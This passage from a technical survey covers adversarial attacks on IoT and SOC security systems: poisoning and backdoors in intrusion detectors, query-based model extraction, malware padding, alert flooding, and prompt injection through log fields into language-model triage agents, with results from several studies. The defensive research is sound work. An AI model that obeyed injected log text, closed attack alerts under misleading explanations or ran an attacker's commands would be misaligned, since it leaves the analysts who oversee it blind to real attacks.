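On ToN-IoT, this gives (0.972 − 0.951) / (0.972 − 0.913) = 36% with 5% of labels flipped, and (0.798 − 0.695) / (0.798 − 0.565) = 44% with 30% flipped. In a clean test set, the share would have stayed the same. Most of the reported loss therefore probably comes from the scoring, and the better models may have withstood random flipping quite well. Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic model, did break down with 30% of ToN-IoT labels flipped. It classified most traffic as attacks, and its false positive rate reached 80.1%.

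### Detectors that keep learning

Retraining on the full history of traffic takes more computation as records accumulate, but a neural network trained only on new records tends to lose its ability to detect old attacks. One solution is to store some old examples and mix them into every update. Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, tested this on CICIDS2017, a dataset of non-IoT network traffic, by training a detector on eight classes introduced in four stages. The detector ended with an accuracy of 0.5% without stored examples, but reached 99.9% when 10% of each class was stored.

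Ariffin and colleagues then attacked the store, assuming an attacker who could write to it but not access the model. Flipping every stored label reduced accuracy to 0.5%, even when the store held only 1% of the training flows, but this is no worse than having no store. The test also exaggerates the danger because normal traffic appeared only in the first stage, which they consider unrealistic. When normal traffic appeared in every stage, a detector with no stored examples still reached 77% accuracy.

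A backdoor in the store was much harder to notice. The attacker changed the timing measurements of some stored examples and labelled them normal, so that attack traffic with the same timing would pass. Overall accuracy stayed between 97.8% and 99.9%. Ariffin and colleagues estimated the backdoor's success rate indirectly, from the increase in missed attacks. Six of their nine estimates lie between 95% and 100%. The other three are above 100%, which is impossible, and Ariffin and colleagues attribute them to small samples and to triggers left over from earlier stages. The trigger is practical because an attacker can set the timing of real packets, but getting write access to the store may be impractical.

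Some detectors update with every new record. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, poisoned five such detectors on IoTID20, a dataset of IoT traffic. As a defence, they also trained the detectors on a second altered copy of each batch. Their best result against label flipping was an F1 of 0.904 with every label flipped, but the same defended model had an accuracy of only 11% when the data was not poisoned, so it would be useless in normal service.

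The undefended detectors are also a poor baseline. Three of the five had an accuracy of 94.2% and a precision of 88.8% on clean data, the same scores a program would get by giving every record the more common label. Two of them kept the same scores with 40% of labels flipped, probably because they were still giving every record that label.

Nwokoye and colleagues also tested alarms that respond to changes in the detector's errors. One type of detector raised no alarms on clean data and 15 when 40% of labels were flipped, but another raised 13 in both cases. An attacker may want to trigger such alarms. Pitropakis, Panaousis and colleagues (2019), in *A Taxonomy and Survey of Attacks Against Machine Learning*, mention attackers who make traffic appear to change so that the system keeps retraining and performs worse.

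### Copying a detector through queries

The number of queries needed to copy a model depends on its type and on how detailed its answers are. Take a logistic regression that separates attacks from normal traffic using 46 measurements, the number of numeric columns in CICIoT2023. If it returns an exact probability p, every answer gives one equation:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w₄₆x₄₆ + b

The 46 weights and b make 47 unknowns, so 47 suitable queries are enough to solve for them. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) calls this an equation-solving attack.

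If the detector returns only "attack" or "normal", the attacker can start with one record of each kind and find the boundary between them by repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half that contains the boundary. Ten queries locate the boundary to about one part in a thousand, and 46 such points determine the whole boundary, so the attack takes about 460 queries. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) likewise notes that scores reveal more per query than labels, but labels can be enough with more queries.

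*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites a 2016 finding that many public services revealed enough for attackers to copy linear models and decision trees efficiently. Explanations make copying easier. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) presents an attack that copies decision trees and random forests exactly if the service explains what change to the input would have changed the answer. An alert that reads "normal if below 30 connections a minute" would be such an explanation. The paper's tests used data about people rather than network traffic.

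To copy a neural network, an attacker usually trains another model on the network's answers, which requires data similar to the target's. In a test on medical images in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the attacker had only very different images to send. The original model was 85.72% accurate, compared with 37.06% for a copy trained on its scores and 40.15% for a copy trained on its labels. Withholding the scores therefore gave no protection in this test, though both copies were much less accurate than the original.

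A copied model's accuracy does not show how closely it matches the original. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that exploit model explanations, recommends reporting how often the two models agree at each query count. It also warns that high agreement on ordinary test data can hide decision-tree branches that those data never reach. In an intrusion detector, such a branch might handle a rare attack.

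### Membership inference

A membership test on an intrusion detector can show whether a certain flow was in the training data. An attacker could use it to find out whether a company is one of the provider's customers, and a botnet's operator could find out whether the provider has already recorded the botnet's traffic.

The attacker needs the flow record and the detector's output for it, preferably with a score. Many attacks also need similar data to train shadow models, which imitate the detector. The attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, so comparing the shadow models' outputs shows how a model responds to records it has trained on. Zaman and colleagues explain that attackers without suitable data can generate some, for example from statistics or by adding noise to real records. Leading attacks train hundreds of shadow models. In *Imitative Membership Inference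 Attack*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead train a small number to copy the target's behaviour closely, and report better results with less than 5% of the computation.

These methods are general and may work less well on network traffic. A camera sends thousands of nearly identical flows, so the detector's confidence may be as high for a new flow as for one from its training set.

### What an outsider can observe

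An outsider cannot carry out even the 47-query attack on a provider's internal detector, because the attack requires seeing the detector's output. A public prediction service returns predictions to anyone with an account, but an internal detector sends its alerts to staff, and the sender of a packet learns at most that a connection has stopped working.

An attacker who signs up for the service or takes over a customer's account is in a better position, because they could send traffic from the customer's site and read the alerts. Those alerts probably arrive late and without exact scores. If there is no alert, the detector may have classified the flow as normal or never examined it. The attacker also can't choose the 46 measurements freely, because the gateway computes them from real packets. Copying the detector this way is possible in principle but would take far more than 460 flows. If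 the provider sends its models to the gateways, the attacker can try to read the model from a gateway's storage instead of querying the detector.

### Malware classifiers

Some cloud services examine programs instead of traffic. A gateway or honeypot uploads a suspicious file, and a classifier decides whether it is malware. *A Holistic Review of Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks in IoT Networks* lists malware detectors, intrusion detectors and device identification systems as the three kinds of IoT security system that attackers target.

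The attacker wants to change a malicious program so that the classifier labels it harmless, but the program must still run on the intended processor and do its job. Unlike an image, a program may crash when a random byte changes. Attackers therefore prefer changes that leave the working code alone, such as adding data that the program never uses.

Suppose a classifier flags any file in which suspicious code makes up more than 30% of the content. A 100 KB program with 40 KB of such code scores 40%. With 40 KB of ordinary data added, the score falls to 40/140, or 29%, and the file passes. A classifier that used the amount of suspicious code instead of its share would still flag the file, but might also flag large, harmless programs with a little suspicious code in many places. Unused data doesn't matter if the detector runs the file in an isolated environment and watches its behaviour, but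 this takes longer, and the malware may stay inactive if it detects the test.

Dunn and colleagues describe an experiment in which a neural network generated altered malware examples until a black-box classifier detected almost none of them. Such a result applies to real malware only if the altered files still work, which someone must check by running them. If the alterations make a file much larger, a small device may not have room for it.

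### Screening the training data

A provenance check records which site, device and labelling process each record came from, and whether anyone has changed it since. It would expose the changes to stored examples in the experiment by Ariffin and colleagues, who recommend protecting the store's integrity. The check can't detect false traffic from a hijacked camera, because the camera did send it. Checking a signature on each upload adds little delay. Knowing the source also lets the provider limit how much each site contributes. In the slow-poisoning example, a limit of 1% would keep the boundary at 30.2.

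A filter can discard records that differ too much from past data. This stops crude poisoning with extreme values, but the boiling frog attack stays just inside the filter's limit. A stricter limit leaves the attacker less room, but it also discards more of the unusual records the attacker did not plant, including the first examples of new attacks. The detector then learns to recognize those attacks later or not at all.

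Another filter, called reject on negative impact, trains the detector with and without a batch of new records and discards the batch if it lowers accuracy. Dunn and colleagues consider this filter much less vulnerable to slow poisoning but complex to operate, and note that it was originally tested only on spam email. The filter also takes a lot of computing. If 500 sites each uploaded a batch every week and each training run took ten minutes, checking every batch separately would take about 83 hours on one machine.

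Measuring that accuracy requires trusted data that the provider has labelled carefully and kept out of training. Such data would expose most serious label flipping. But with 2,000 records and a detector that is 95% accurate, the measurement has a standard error of about half a percentage point, and Ariffin and colleagues' backdoor lowered accuracy by only 0.03 points when the store held 1% of the flows. Even a very large trusted set would not reveal the backdoor clearly unless it contained attack traffic with the trigger. At one minute per record, an analyst needs about 33 hours to label 2,000 records and has to repeat the work as traffic changes.

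### Limiting queries and outputs

A limit of 100 queries a day would make the 460-query attack take five days but would not affect the 47-query attack. An attacker with several accounts can also divide the queries among them. Limits are more useful against attacks on neural networks, because those attacks generally need many more queries. For a detector that examines customers' traffic, each flow is a query, so a strict limit would leave some traffic unchecked.

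Zaman and colleagues list returning only labels, or clipped scores, as one defence against membership inference. This also stops an attacker from solving the equations above directly, but the attacker can still use labels to search for the boundary. The provider can keep the exact scores for its own analysts, so detection need not suffer, but customers who rank their own alerts would lose useful information.

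### Returning to an earlier model

A provider that keeps old versions of its detector can replace a poisoned one within minutes, but choosing which version to restore is difficult. If slow poisoning began eight weeks before anyone noticed, the provider has to go back more than eight weeks and loses everything the detector has learned about new attacks since then. The provider must also remove the poisoned records from the training data and the store of old examples, or the next retraining will poison the detector again.

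Harbi and colleagues describe machine unlearning as an alternative, in which the provider removes the influence of the poisoned records from the model and keeps the rest. The provider needs good provenance data to identify those records. A provider can also run each new version alongside the old one for a week and investigate where they disagree before switching. That would probably expose a sudden collapse in performance, but it would reveal a backdoor only if someone used the trigger during that week. Customers would also wait a week longer for protection against new attacks.

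## Attacks on alert ranking and language models in security operations centres

Even a good detector can raise more alerts than analysts have time to read. A security operations centre (SOC) therefore uses software to combine, rank and summarise them. An attacker who manipulates this software can escape the analysts' notice even after the detector has raised an alert.

### From log to response

Suppose a hijacked door camera tries hundreds of user names on the camera maker's update server. The server logs each failed login with the time, the camera's address and the attempted name. These entries go to a security information and event management system (SIEM), where the SOC stores and searches its logs. Rules and detectors turn some entries into signals, such as "many failed logins from one address". Correlation joins signals about the same device or account into one alert, and a formula or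 model ranks it. In the first round of triage, an analyst or a language model closes the alert or passes it on for deeper investigation. A language model may also summarise the alert and recommend a response, such as disconnecting the camera.

Each step filters out most of what it receives. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a company modelled on published descriptions of Google's systems, where 422,509 events a day became 4,732 signals and then 85 alerts. Mistakes in triage are hard to correct because, as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, a closed alert may get no further review.

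The models in this chain can run in different places. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a cloud model only to choose a specialist model on the organisation's own servers. The specialist grades the risk from low to critical and writes its answer in a format that response software can read. An attack that makes the cloud model choose the wrong specialist belongs to the cloud layer, while an attack on the specialist's grade belongs to the fog layer if the specialist runs on a nearby server that handles several sites.

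### Why alerts need ranking

Suppose a provider's detector examines a million flows a day, of which 100 are malicious. It detects 99% of the malicious flows and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others:

- true alerts: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- false alerts: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- share of alerts that are real: 99 / 1,099 ≈ 9%

Catching every malicious flow would raise the share of alerts that are true to only 9.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would help more, raising the share to about 50%, because harmless flows far outnumber malicious ones.

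Reading all 1,099 alerts at five minutes each would take about 92 hours, or more than eleven eight-hour analyst shifts. A team that has time for only 200 and reads them in order of arrival will see about 18 of the 99 real ones. A perfect ranking would put all 99 among the first 200, but the team would miss any attack that an imperfect ranking placed lower.

Canale therefore measured how many attacks each method finds before it raises ten false alerts a day. Fixed attack patterns found 73% of the attacks overall but none within that limit, because they raised 4,640 false alerts a day. A method that combined better-tuned signals across linked accounts and devices found 71% within the limit. The limit is harder to meet as a network grows. When the simulated company had ten times the people and traffic, the share of attacks that one method found within the limit fell from 62% to 32%.

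### Flooding the queue

In alert flooding, an attacker sends traffic that the detector will mistake for attacks. If this adds 10,000 false alerts to the example, only 0.9% of all alerts are real, and a team that reads 200 alerts in order of arrival will see about two real ones.

*Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2013) describes two tools from the early 2000s, Stick and Snot, that used the published rules of Snort, a free intrusion detector, to generate traffic that triggers false alerts. A large enough flood of this traffic can overload the detector so that it loses alerts or stops working.

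A SOC can limit the number of alerts during a flood, but it might drop alerts about real attacks. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) proposes keeping alerts that fit a known sequence of attack steps. An attacker who knows those sequences could imitate them, although this takes more planning than sending random false attacks.

*RADAMS* (2021) models analysts who leave an alert unfinished when new ones arrive, so an attacker could interrupt the investigation of a real attack with a few well-timed feints, without filling the whole queue. *Probabilistic Modeling and Inference for Obfuscated Cyber Attack Sequences* (2018) explains that extra alerts can also confuse correlation by separating the related steps of an attack, and that an attacker can repeat earlier steps to hide how far the attack has got.

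A flood of alerts is an adversarial attack on machine learning if it exploits the way a model correlates or ranks them, and an ordinary attack on availability if it only wears out analysts.

### Lowering an alert's rank

Many ranking methods give less weight to signals that occur often. In the version that Canale recommends, the weight is:

w = s / (1 + f/10)

Here s is the signal's original score and f is the number of times its rule fires in a day. Each new signal about a device changes the device's risk from r to:

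new r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

A risk of 0.7 or more can produce an alert. Suppose the signal "camera contacted an unfamiliar address" has a score of 0.9. If the rule fires once a day, the signal's weight is 0.9 / 1.1 = 0.82, which is enough for an alert on its own. If an attacker makes other hijacked cameras set off the same rule 50 times a day, the weight falls to 0.9 / 6 = 0.15. The signal remains in the log, but the camera's risk is far below the threshold. The attacker has to use other cameras because repeated signals about the same camera would add to its risk.

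In Canale, this effect occurred without an attacker causing it. When employees installed 300 new, harmless programs a day, the detection rate for attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%.

The same design sends rare, severe signals straight to analysts, but only if the rule fires fewer than five times a day. An attacker could therefore block this route too by triggering a few false alarms. Limiting how much each device contributes to f would make the attack harder, though an attacker with many hijacked cameras could still get around it.

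### Logs as a route for prompt injection

The calendar attack on Gemini used indirect prompt injection, in which a model treats text it retrieves as an instruction. An attacker who targets a SOC doesn't have to find a way to deliver the text, because security logs are meant to record what attackers do. A server may log the user name from a failed login, the requested web address and the browser's user-agent string, all of which the sender can choose without having an account.

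The model can't ignore these fields, because they often contain the evidence. For example, an attempt to break into a database through a website may appear only in the requested address. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster at the security conference DEF CON 34, lists the possible harms as suppressed detections, decoy investigations, blocked analysis and misuse of the model's tools.

A gateway's flow records consist mostly of numbers, so an attacker can insert less text into them. But IoT logs contain some text that a device or its user can choose, such as device names, domain names and attempted logins. An attack through one of these fields enters at the device or gateway but belongs to the cloud layer if the model that reads the log runs in a data centre.

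### Tests with injected logs

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini on three tasks: classifying a log entry, summarising it and recommending a response. They ran each task with four kinds of injection under four levels of defence, making 48 combinations. Each combination used 200 synthetic log entries, 120 of them malicious, with fields modelled on two datasets of general network traffic, not IoT traffic.

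The first kind of injection was a direct command to ignore earlier instructions. The second was falsely attributed to someone with authority in the SOC. The third imitated the prompt's structure, so that the log seemed to end and be followed by a verdict of harmless. The fourth disguised a command as encoded text and never worked. The table gives the success rates of the other three.

| Task and injection | Basic prompt | Labelled fields | Labels and keyword filter | Labels and fixed answers |
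|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, direct command | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Classification, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classification, false structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, direct command | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, false structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Response, direct command | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
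| Response, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Response, false structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Classification was the only task in which direct commands always failed. Summaries were the most vulnerable because they could mislead an analyst without calling the attack harmless. Pandey and Bhujang counted an attack as successful if the summary left it out, accepted the injected instruction or contradicted the log by judging the activity harmless. In the 96% case, a monitor that looked only for an explicit "benign" label would have found none of the successes.

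The rates have margins of error of about 7 to 9 percentage points, so many of the smaller differences may be chance. Pandey and Bhujang do not report testing the same malicious entries without injections. However, the fake encoded text never succeeded on any task, which suggests that the model rarely made these mistakes on its own. The study is limited more by its use of a single small model from 2024.

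*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the source of the 88% success rate that Canale cites, reports a much higher average. Its benchmark, LogInject, contains 12,847 general network log entries, 2,569 of them adversarial. Without defences, attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average across three commercial language models, and up to 88.2% of the time. The attackers aimed to hide activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output. These goals are broader than getting an attack labelled harmless, so the 83.4% isn't directly comparable with Pandey and Bhujang's classification rates.

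A SOC assistant may search a large log store and pass only a few entries to the language model. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel*, a newsletter report, tested this arrangement with network security logs and five open-source models. The attack succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs, or 16.1%. The attack could work only when the search retrieved the poisoned entry, which may partly explain the lower rate.

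An attacker who can influence training may not need to inject anything into the logs. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) fine-tuned two small language models on data that introduced a bias. Alerts that exploited the bias completely bypassed a simple alert investigator built on these models.

### Attacks that triage misses anyway

Language models also close alerts from real attacks when nobody is trying to mislead them. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of enterprise logs through a SIEM and gave language-model agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from attacks. The agents, organised in five common ways, had to search the logs before deciding whether to close each alert. Depending on the design, they missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts.

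The agents often treated an empty search result as a sign that an alert was harmless. When their searches for surrounding activity found nothing, four of the five approaches closed at least 88% of the attack alerts. This could be a particular problem with IoT devices, since cheap sensors may keep no logs to search. Asking a model to check its own work led to more errors. One form of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but turned 79 correct ones into errors.

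Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it and a third judges the result. AIDA also requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other approaches.

AIDA's score is less impressive than it looks because two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false escalations, slightly better than AIDA. The agents had no information about this pattern in advance, but a SOC that kept records of its past alerts might find it there.

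Canale counted whole attacks instead of alerts, because an attack may set off several alerts and disappears from the analysts' queue only if triage closes all of them. In a two-day simulation with 73 attacks, correlation detected 39. The table shows how many of those 39 attacks triage then removed. The logs imitate those of a company's offices and data centres, not those of IoT devices.

| Triage | Detected attacks lost | False alerts a day |
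|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 17 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, limited closure | 11 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 4 | 12 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 4, rare severe signals bypass it | 9 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 4 with search tools | 9 | 9.3 |

Each model, used alone, removed about 90% of the false alerts but also 31% to 44% of the detected attacks. The simulation had far more attacks than a real company would see, and 57% of the alerts sent for triage were real, compared with 9% in the worked example, so the exact trade-off would differ in practice.

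Fixed injected instructions had almost no effect on these models, causing flash-lite to close one case and Gemini 4 none. An attacker who could see the verdict and try again did better by inventing an innocent explanation, such as approved maintenance or a routine health check. Flash-lite had correctly kept 27 test cases open, and the attacker got it to close 22% of them at the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Gemini 4 closed 17% of 24 cases at the first attempt and no more within four attempts.

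These rates depend on feedback that a SOC rarely gives an outsider, although an attacker might infer a verdict from whether the SOC blocks the device. Repeated attempts are also risky, because the models classified the activity as malicious in more than 80% of them.

### Separating data from instructions

Labelled fields mark which parts of a prompt are untrusted data. In Pandey and Bhujang's classification test, labels cut the success rate of false-authority attacks from 68% to 15% but made no difference to false-structure attacks. In summaries, false-structure attacks still succeeded 75% of the time.

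Adding a keyword filter reduced that 75% to 27%. But a filter can miss new wording, and an attacker can split an instruction across several log entries that look harmless individually. Splitting instructions this way succeeded 76.4% of the time in LogInject. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026) reports that its filter stopped 18 of 20 injections in general system logs. With so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be between about 70% and 97%.

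Restricting the model to a few fixed answers prevents it from repeating the attacker's text, but the text can still influence which answer it chooses. Fixed answers raised the success rate of false-authority attacks on classification to 33%, from 15% with labels alone.

Karanjai and colleagues combined input filters, stricter prompts and output checks. This reduced attack success by 90.4%, but 8.4% of attacks still succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. Real attempts are probably not independent, because a defence that stops one may stop similar ones.

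A SOC can also remove the attacker's text before the model reads it. *NLLog* (2026), a system designed to make logs easier to understand, rewrites each type of log line as a plain sentence and masks highly variable values. This would block many injections but could also remove the web address or user name that identifies the attack. None of these methods stops an attacker from misleading the model with an innocent explanation, such as a false maintenance record, because the record is data and contains no instruction.

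### Rules and limits on closure

Independent rules can send an alert to analysts regardless of the language model's output. Canale's complete system does this for rare, severe signals and for any alert with a risk of 0.9 or more. The model can close the rest only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9.

Over three simulated periods, the system detected 127 of 209 attacks. The rules sent 102 of these to analysts, and Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25. It also cut false alerts from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. An adaptive attacker failed to hide any of the seven attacks it targeted. It got Gemini 4 to close the targeted alert in two of them, but both attacks had another alert that the attacker couldn't influence. In three further simulations, created after Canale had fixed the design, Gemini 4 lost four detected attacks.

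Much of the improvement came from better correlation. In one simulation, Gemini 4 kept 37% of all attacks in the queue when it received alerts from a simpler correlation method, and 67% when it received them from one that also linked related devices and accounts. False alerts were 3.3 a day in both cases. Removing the limits on closure would have lost four more of the 209 attacks. The rules were also much weaker against unfamiliar attacks. The system detected 88% of attacks of the types Canale had used to tune it, but only 17% of other attacks.

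A confidence limit works only if the model's confidence reflects how likely its answer is to be correct. Small models that Canale trained for triage output a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, so the limit never stopped any of their answers.

The training reward can also encourage a model to close too many alerts. When Canale used reinforcement learning, closing a false alert earned 1 point and closing an attack lost 1. Sending an attack for review earned 0.5, and sending a false alert for review earned nothing. If an alert has a probability p of being an attack, closing it earns 1 − 2p on average and reviewing it earns 0.5p. Closing therefore earns more whenever p is below 0.4, and the average p in the worked example is 0.09. After this training, the model closed 43% to 86% of attack alerts of unfamiliar types, up from 36%. Canale considers the reward a possible explanation but couldn't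 confirm it.

### Human review and automatic response

Human review helps only if analysts see the alerts that matter. If a model closes 1,000 alerts a day and analysts recheck 50 at random, they have a 5% chance of finding any particular mistake. They also need the original log entries, because a misleading summary may leave out the evidence.

The risk is greater when a model can act on what it reads. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that read cloud logs and run commands to repair faults. In the "active" condition, agents ran the attacker's command in 0% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and up to 86.2% with Llama 3.3 70B. Telling the agents not to carry out repairs cut the rate to 0% for most models, but only to 30% for Llama. Results also depend on the software around the model. SC Media reports that a different poisoned-log attack worked 90% of the time against a coding tool that used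 Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both tests concerned software maintenance, not SOC triage or IoT logs.

Canale compared human review with automatic response in simulation. When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes, with 76 reviews a day. Automatic response took a median of 8.9 minutes and needed six reviews a day, but contained 17 attacks. It also made about 16 interventions a day, two of them against harmless activity. Two mistakes a day might be tolerable if each briefly disconnects a door camera, but not if one disconnects a heart monitor.

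## Attacks that cross layers

Traffic from a door camera can become training data for a detector in the cloud, and the gateway in the same house can receive the retrained detector in its next update. An attack can therefore move up from the device to the cloud through the data, or down from the cloud to the gateway through the model. It can also affect several layers at once when their detectors examine the same traffic, because an input that evades one detector may evade the others.

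### Data moving up

Poisoning is the best-known upward attack, but false data can also mislead a higher layer without changing its model. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning based Partial-model Attack in IoT*, simulated 20 devices that send readings to a fusion centre, a program that combines them into one yes-or-no decision. The attacker controls eight of the devices and trains a neural network on the centre's past decisions to predict the next one. The attacker then sends false readings only in selected rounds, ideally when the outcome is close. Up to 83% of the attempts reversed the decision.

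That figure leaves out the rounds in which the attacker did nothing. The readings also came from simple bell-curve distributions, so real sensors could give a very different result. If the fusion centre runs on a fog node, the attack enters through the devices and targets the fog layer.

### Models and updates moving down

*A Hierarchical IDS for Zero-Day Attack Detection in Internet of Medical Things* (2025) describes a design in which the cloud trains and updates the detectors for all layers. In *A Scalable Hierarchical Intrusion Detection System for Internet of Vehicles* (2025), the lower layers also send their detections to the cloud, which uses them to improve the detectors. A mistake in the cloud's training can therefore reach every vehicle or hospital that receives the update.

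Attackers can also interfere with what higher layers send down to devices. Dang and colleagues list model substitution among the threats to gateways, since a hijacked gateway could pass a different model to the devices behind it.

Even a legitimate update can weaken a defence. Xu and Li warn that it can change the model's internal values, so a detector of adversarial inputs calibrated on the old values fails quickly. The operator therefore has to recalibrate the detector after each update.

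Sending models down also puts copies within reach of anyone who buys a gateway, however well the provider guards its data centre.

### From a hijacked camera to every gateway

Suppose an attacker hijacks cameras in several homes. The cameras send login attempts in packets of one unusual length, slowly enough for the provider's cloud detector to label them normal. The attacker hopes that, after retraining on this traffic, the detector will treat that length as a sign of normal traffic and let through much faster attacks that use it.

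| Step | What must hold | Check that could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras send the traffic | The attacker controls the cameras and their gateways let the traffic through | Checks on device software, rate limits at the gateway |
| The records enter the training data | The provider's sample includes them and its filters accept them | A limit on each site's share, an outlier filter |
| The records get the label "normal" | The current detector misses the attack and no analyst corrects the label | Labels from a source other than the detector |
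| Retraining creates the weakness | The model links the packet length to normal traffic | Tests on trusted attack traffic, comparison with another model |
| Gateways install the new model | The weakness survives compression and release tests | Tests on the compressed copy, staged release |
| The real attack passes | The attacker acts before the provider replaces the model, and no other detector raises an alarm | A detector that uses different data |

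The attacker may need very few poisoned records. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, created backdoors by poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data, with almost no loss of performance on clean traffic. If the same share were enough here, the attacker would need only ten poisoned records in a training set of a million. If the cameras sent 1,000 poisoned flows a week, a provider that samples 1% of its traffic would collect about ten of them in that week. Limiting each site's share of the training data would hardly restrict an attacker who needs so few records.

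Spelter and colleagues look for trigger features by making limited changes to inputs. They also compare the detector's behaviour with that of a distilled baseline, a model trained to imitate another model's outputs. This check can be run between retraining and release. It probably depends on the baseline not also learning the backdoor.

An attacker is less likely to succeed when the attack must pass every step. If each of five checks independently stopped half the attempts, only one in 32 would succeed. But if a provider retrains every week, the attacker gets 52 attempts a year, and the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (31/32)⁵², or 81%. The real chance is probably lower, because a check that stops an attack once is likely to stop it again. A single success can also have lasting effects. Ariffin and colleagues point out that a store of old training examples carries a corruption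 into every later update.

No published experiment appears to follow one attack through all six steps. Researchers have poisoned detectors on IoT datasets, and Spelter and colleagues have demonstrated backdoors in detectors of the same general kind. The path from the cameras through the provider's sampling and labelling is an inference from how such services could work. The backdoor's survival after compression for a gateway is also an inference.

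### Three detectors that each miss 5%

Suppose detectors on the device, at the gateway and in the cloud each miss 5% of attack inputs, and an alarm from any one of them is enough. If their errors are independent, all three miss 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 0.0125% of the attacks. If they make identical errors, all three miss 5%, and the extra detectors add nothing. Between these extremes, the result depends on how many of one detector's misses the next detector also misses:

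| Share of misses that the next detector also misses | Attacks that all three miss |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 0.0125% |
| 20% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 1.25% |
| 90% | 4.05% |
| 100% (identical) | 5% |

With a share of 50%, a hundred times as many attacks get through as with independent errors.

The arrangement of the detectors matters as much as their overlap. In some systems, a higher layer examines only what the layer below has flagged. For example, a camera may upload video only when its own model reports a person. An attack then escapes if any one of the three detectors misses it. If each detector catches 95% of attacks and their errors are independent, 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% of attacks escape, almost three times the 5% that escape a single detector. Having every detector examine everything avoids this problem, but their false alarms add up. If each raises a false alarm on 0.1% of a million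 harmless flows, three independent detectors produce about 3,000 false alarms instead of 1,000.

The 5% is also an error rate on ordinary attacks, and an attacker can raise it. Suppose an attacker alters traffic so that each of four detectors misses 90% of it. If all four examine the same altered flows, at least 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 60% pass all of them, even if no two detectors catch the same flow. With independent errors, 0.9⁴, or about 66%, would pass, so independence gives little protection once an attack works against each detector separately.

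### How much overlap do experiments find?

An attack trained against one detector may evade another almost every time or almost never. In the Raspberry Pi experiment by North and colleagues, a port scanner trained this way evaded a second detector 99.8%, 65.0% or 0.4% of the time, depending on the pair. All the detectors were trained on the same data and used the same 154 features, so sharing data and features does not by itself determine how well an attack transfers.

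Shared training data and features probably make it easier for one attack to fool detectors at several layers. Detectors trained on the same mislabelled records can learn the same mistake. If two detectors both rely on packet length, padding the packets can mislead both, even if one is a decision tree and the other a neural network. Resource limits favour different types of model at different layers, with linear models near the devices, ensembles at gateways and deep networks in the cloud, as Nawasra and Abualkibash recommend. This variety helps less if the provider trains all the models on one dataset.

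Training models on different data can nearly eliminate the transfer of attacks between them. *Demystifying the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Networks* (2021) reports attacks that succeeded 98% to 100% of the time against a network trained on one dataset, such as the IoT botnet data in N-BaIoT, but only 0% to about 5% of the time against a network of the same design trained on another dataset. Detectors at two layers of one system would usually be trained on more similar traffic, so they would probably share more errors.

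Tests that alter flow records instead of packets can overstate how well attacks transfer between detectors. In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) created adversarial records on a simple neural network and tried them on other detectors. Up to 80.3% of the records broke basic rules, for example by naming two protocols at once. Removing these records lowered the attacks' measured severity by as much as 52.1% on a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between classes, and by more than 50% on several convolutional networks. The study used NSL-KDD, an old dataset of general network traffic, so the exact reductions may not apply to IoT traffic.

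### A full model and its compressed copy

A gateway may run a compressed copy of the cloud's detector. Recent measurements of how well attacks transfer between such copies come mainly from images and medical signals, not network traffic.

Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, tested networks that recognise imagined movements from electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of electrical activity in the brain. They measured transfer as follows:

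transfer efficiency = (clean accuracy − accuracy under transferred attack) / (clean accuracy − accuracy under direct attack)

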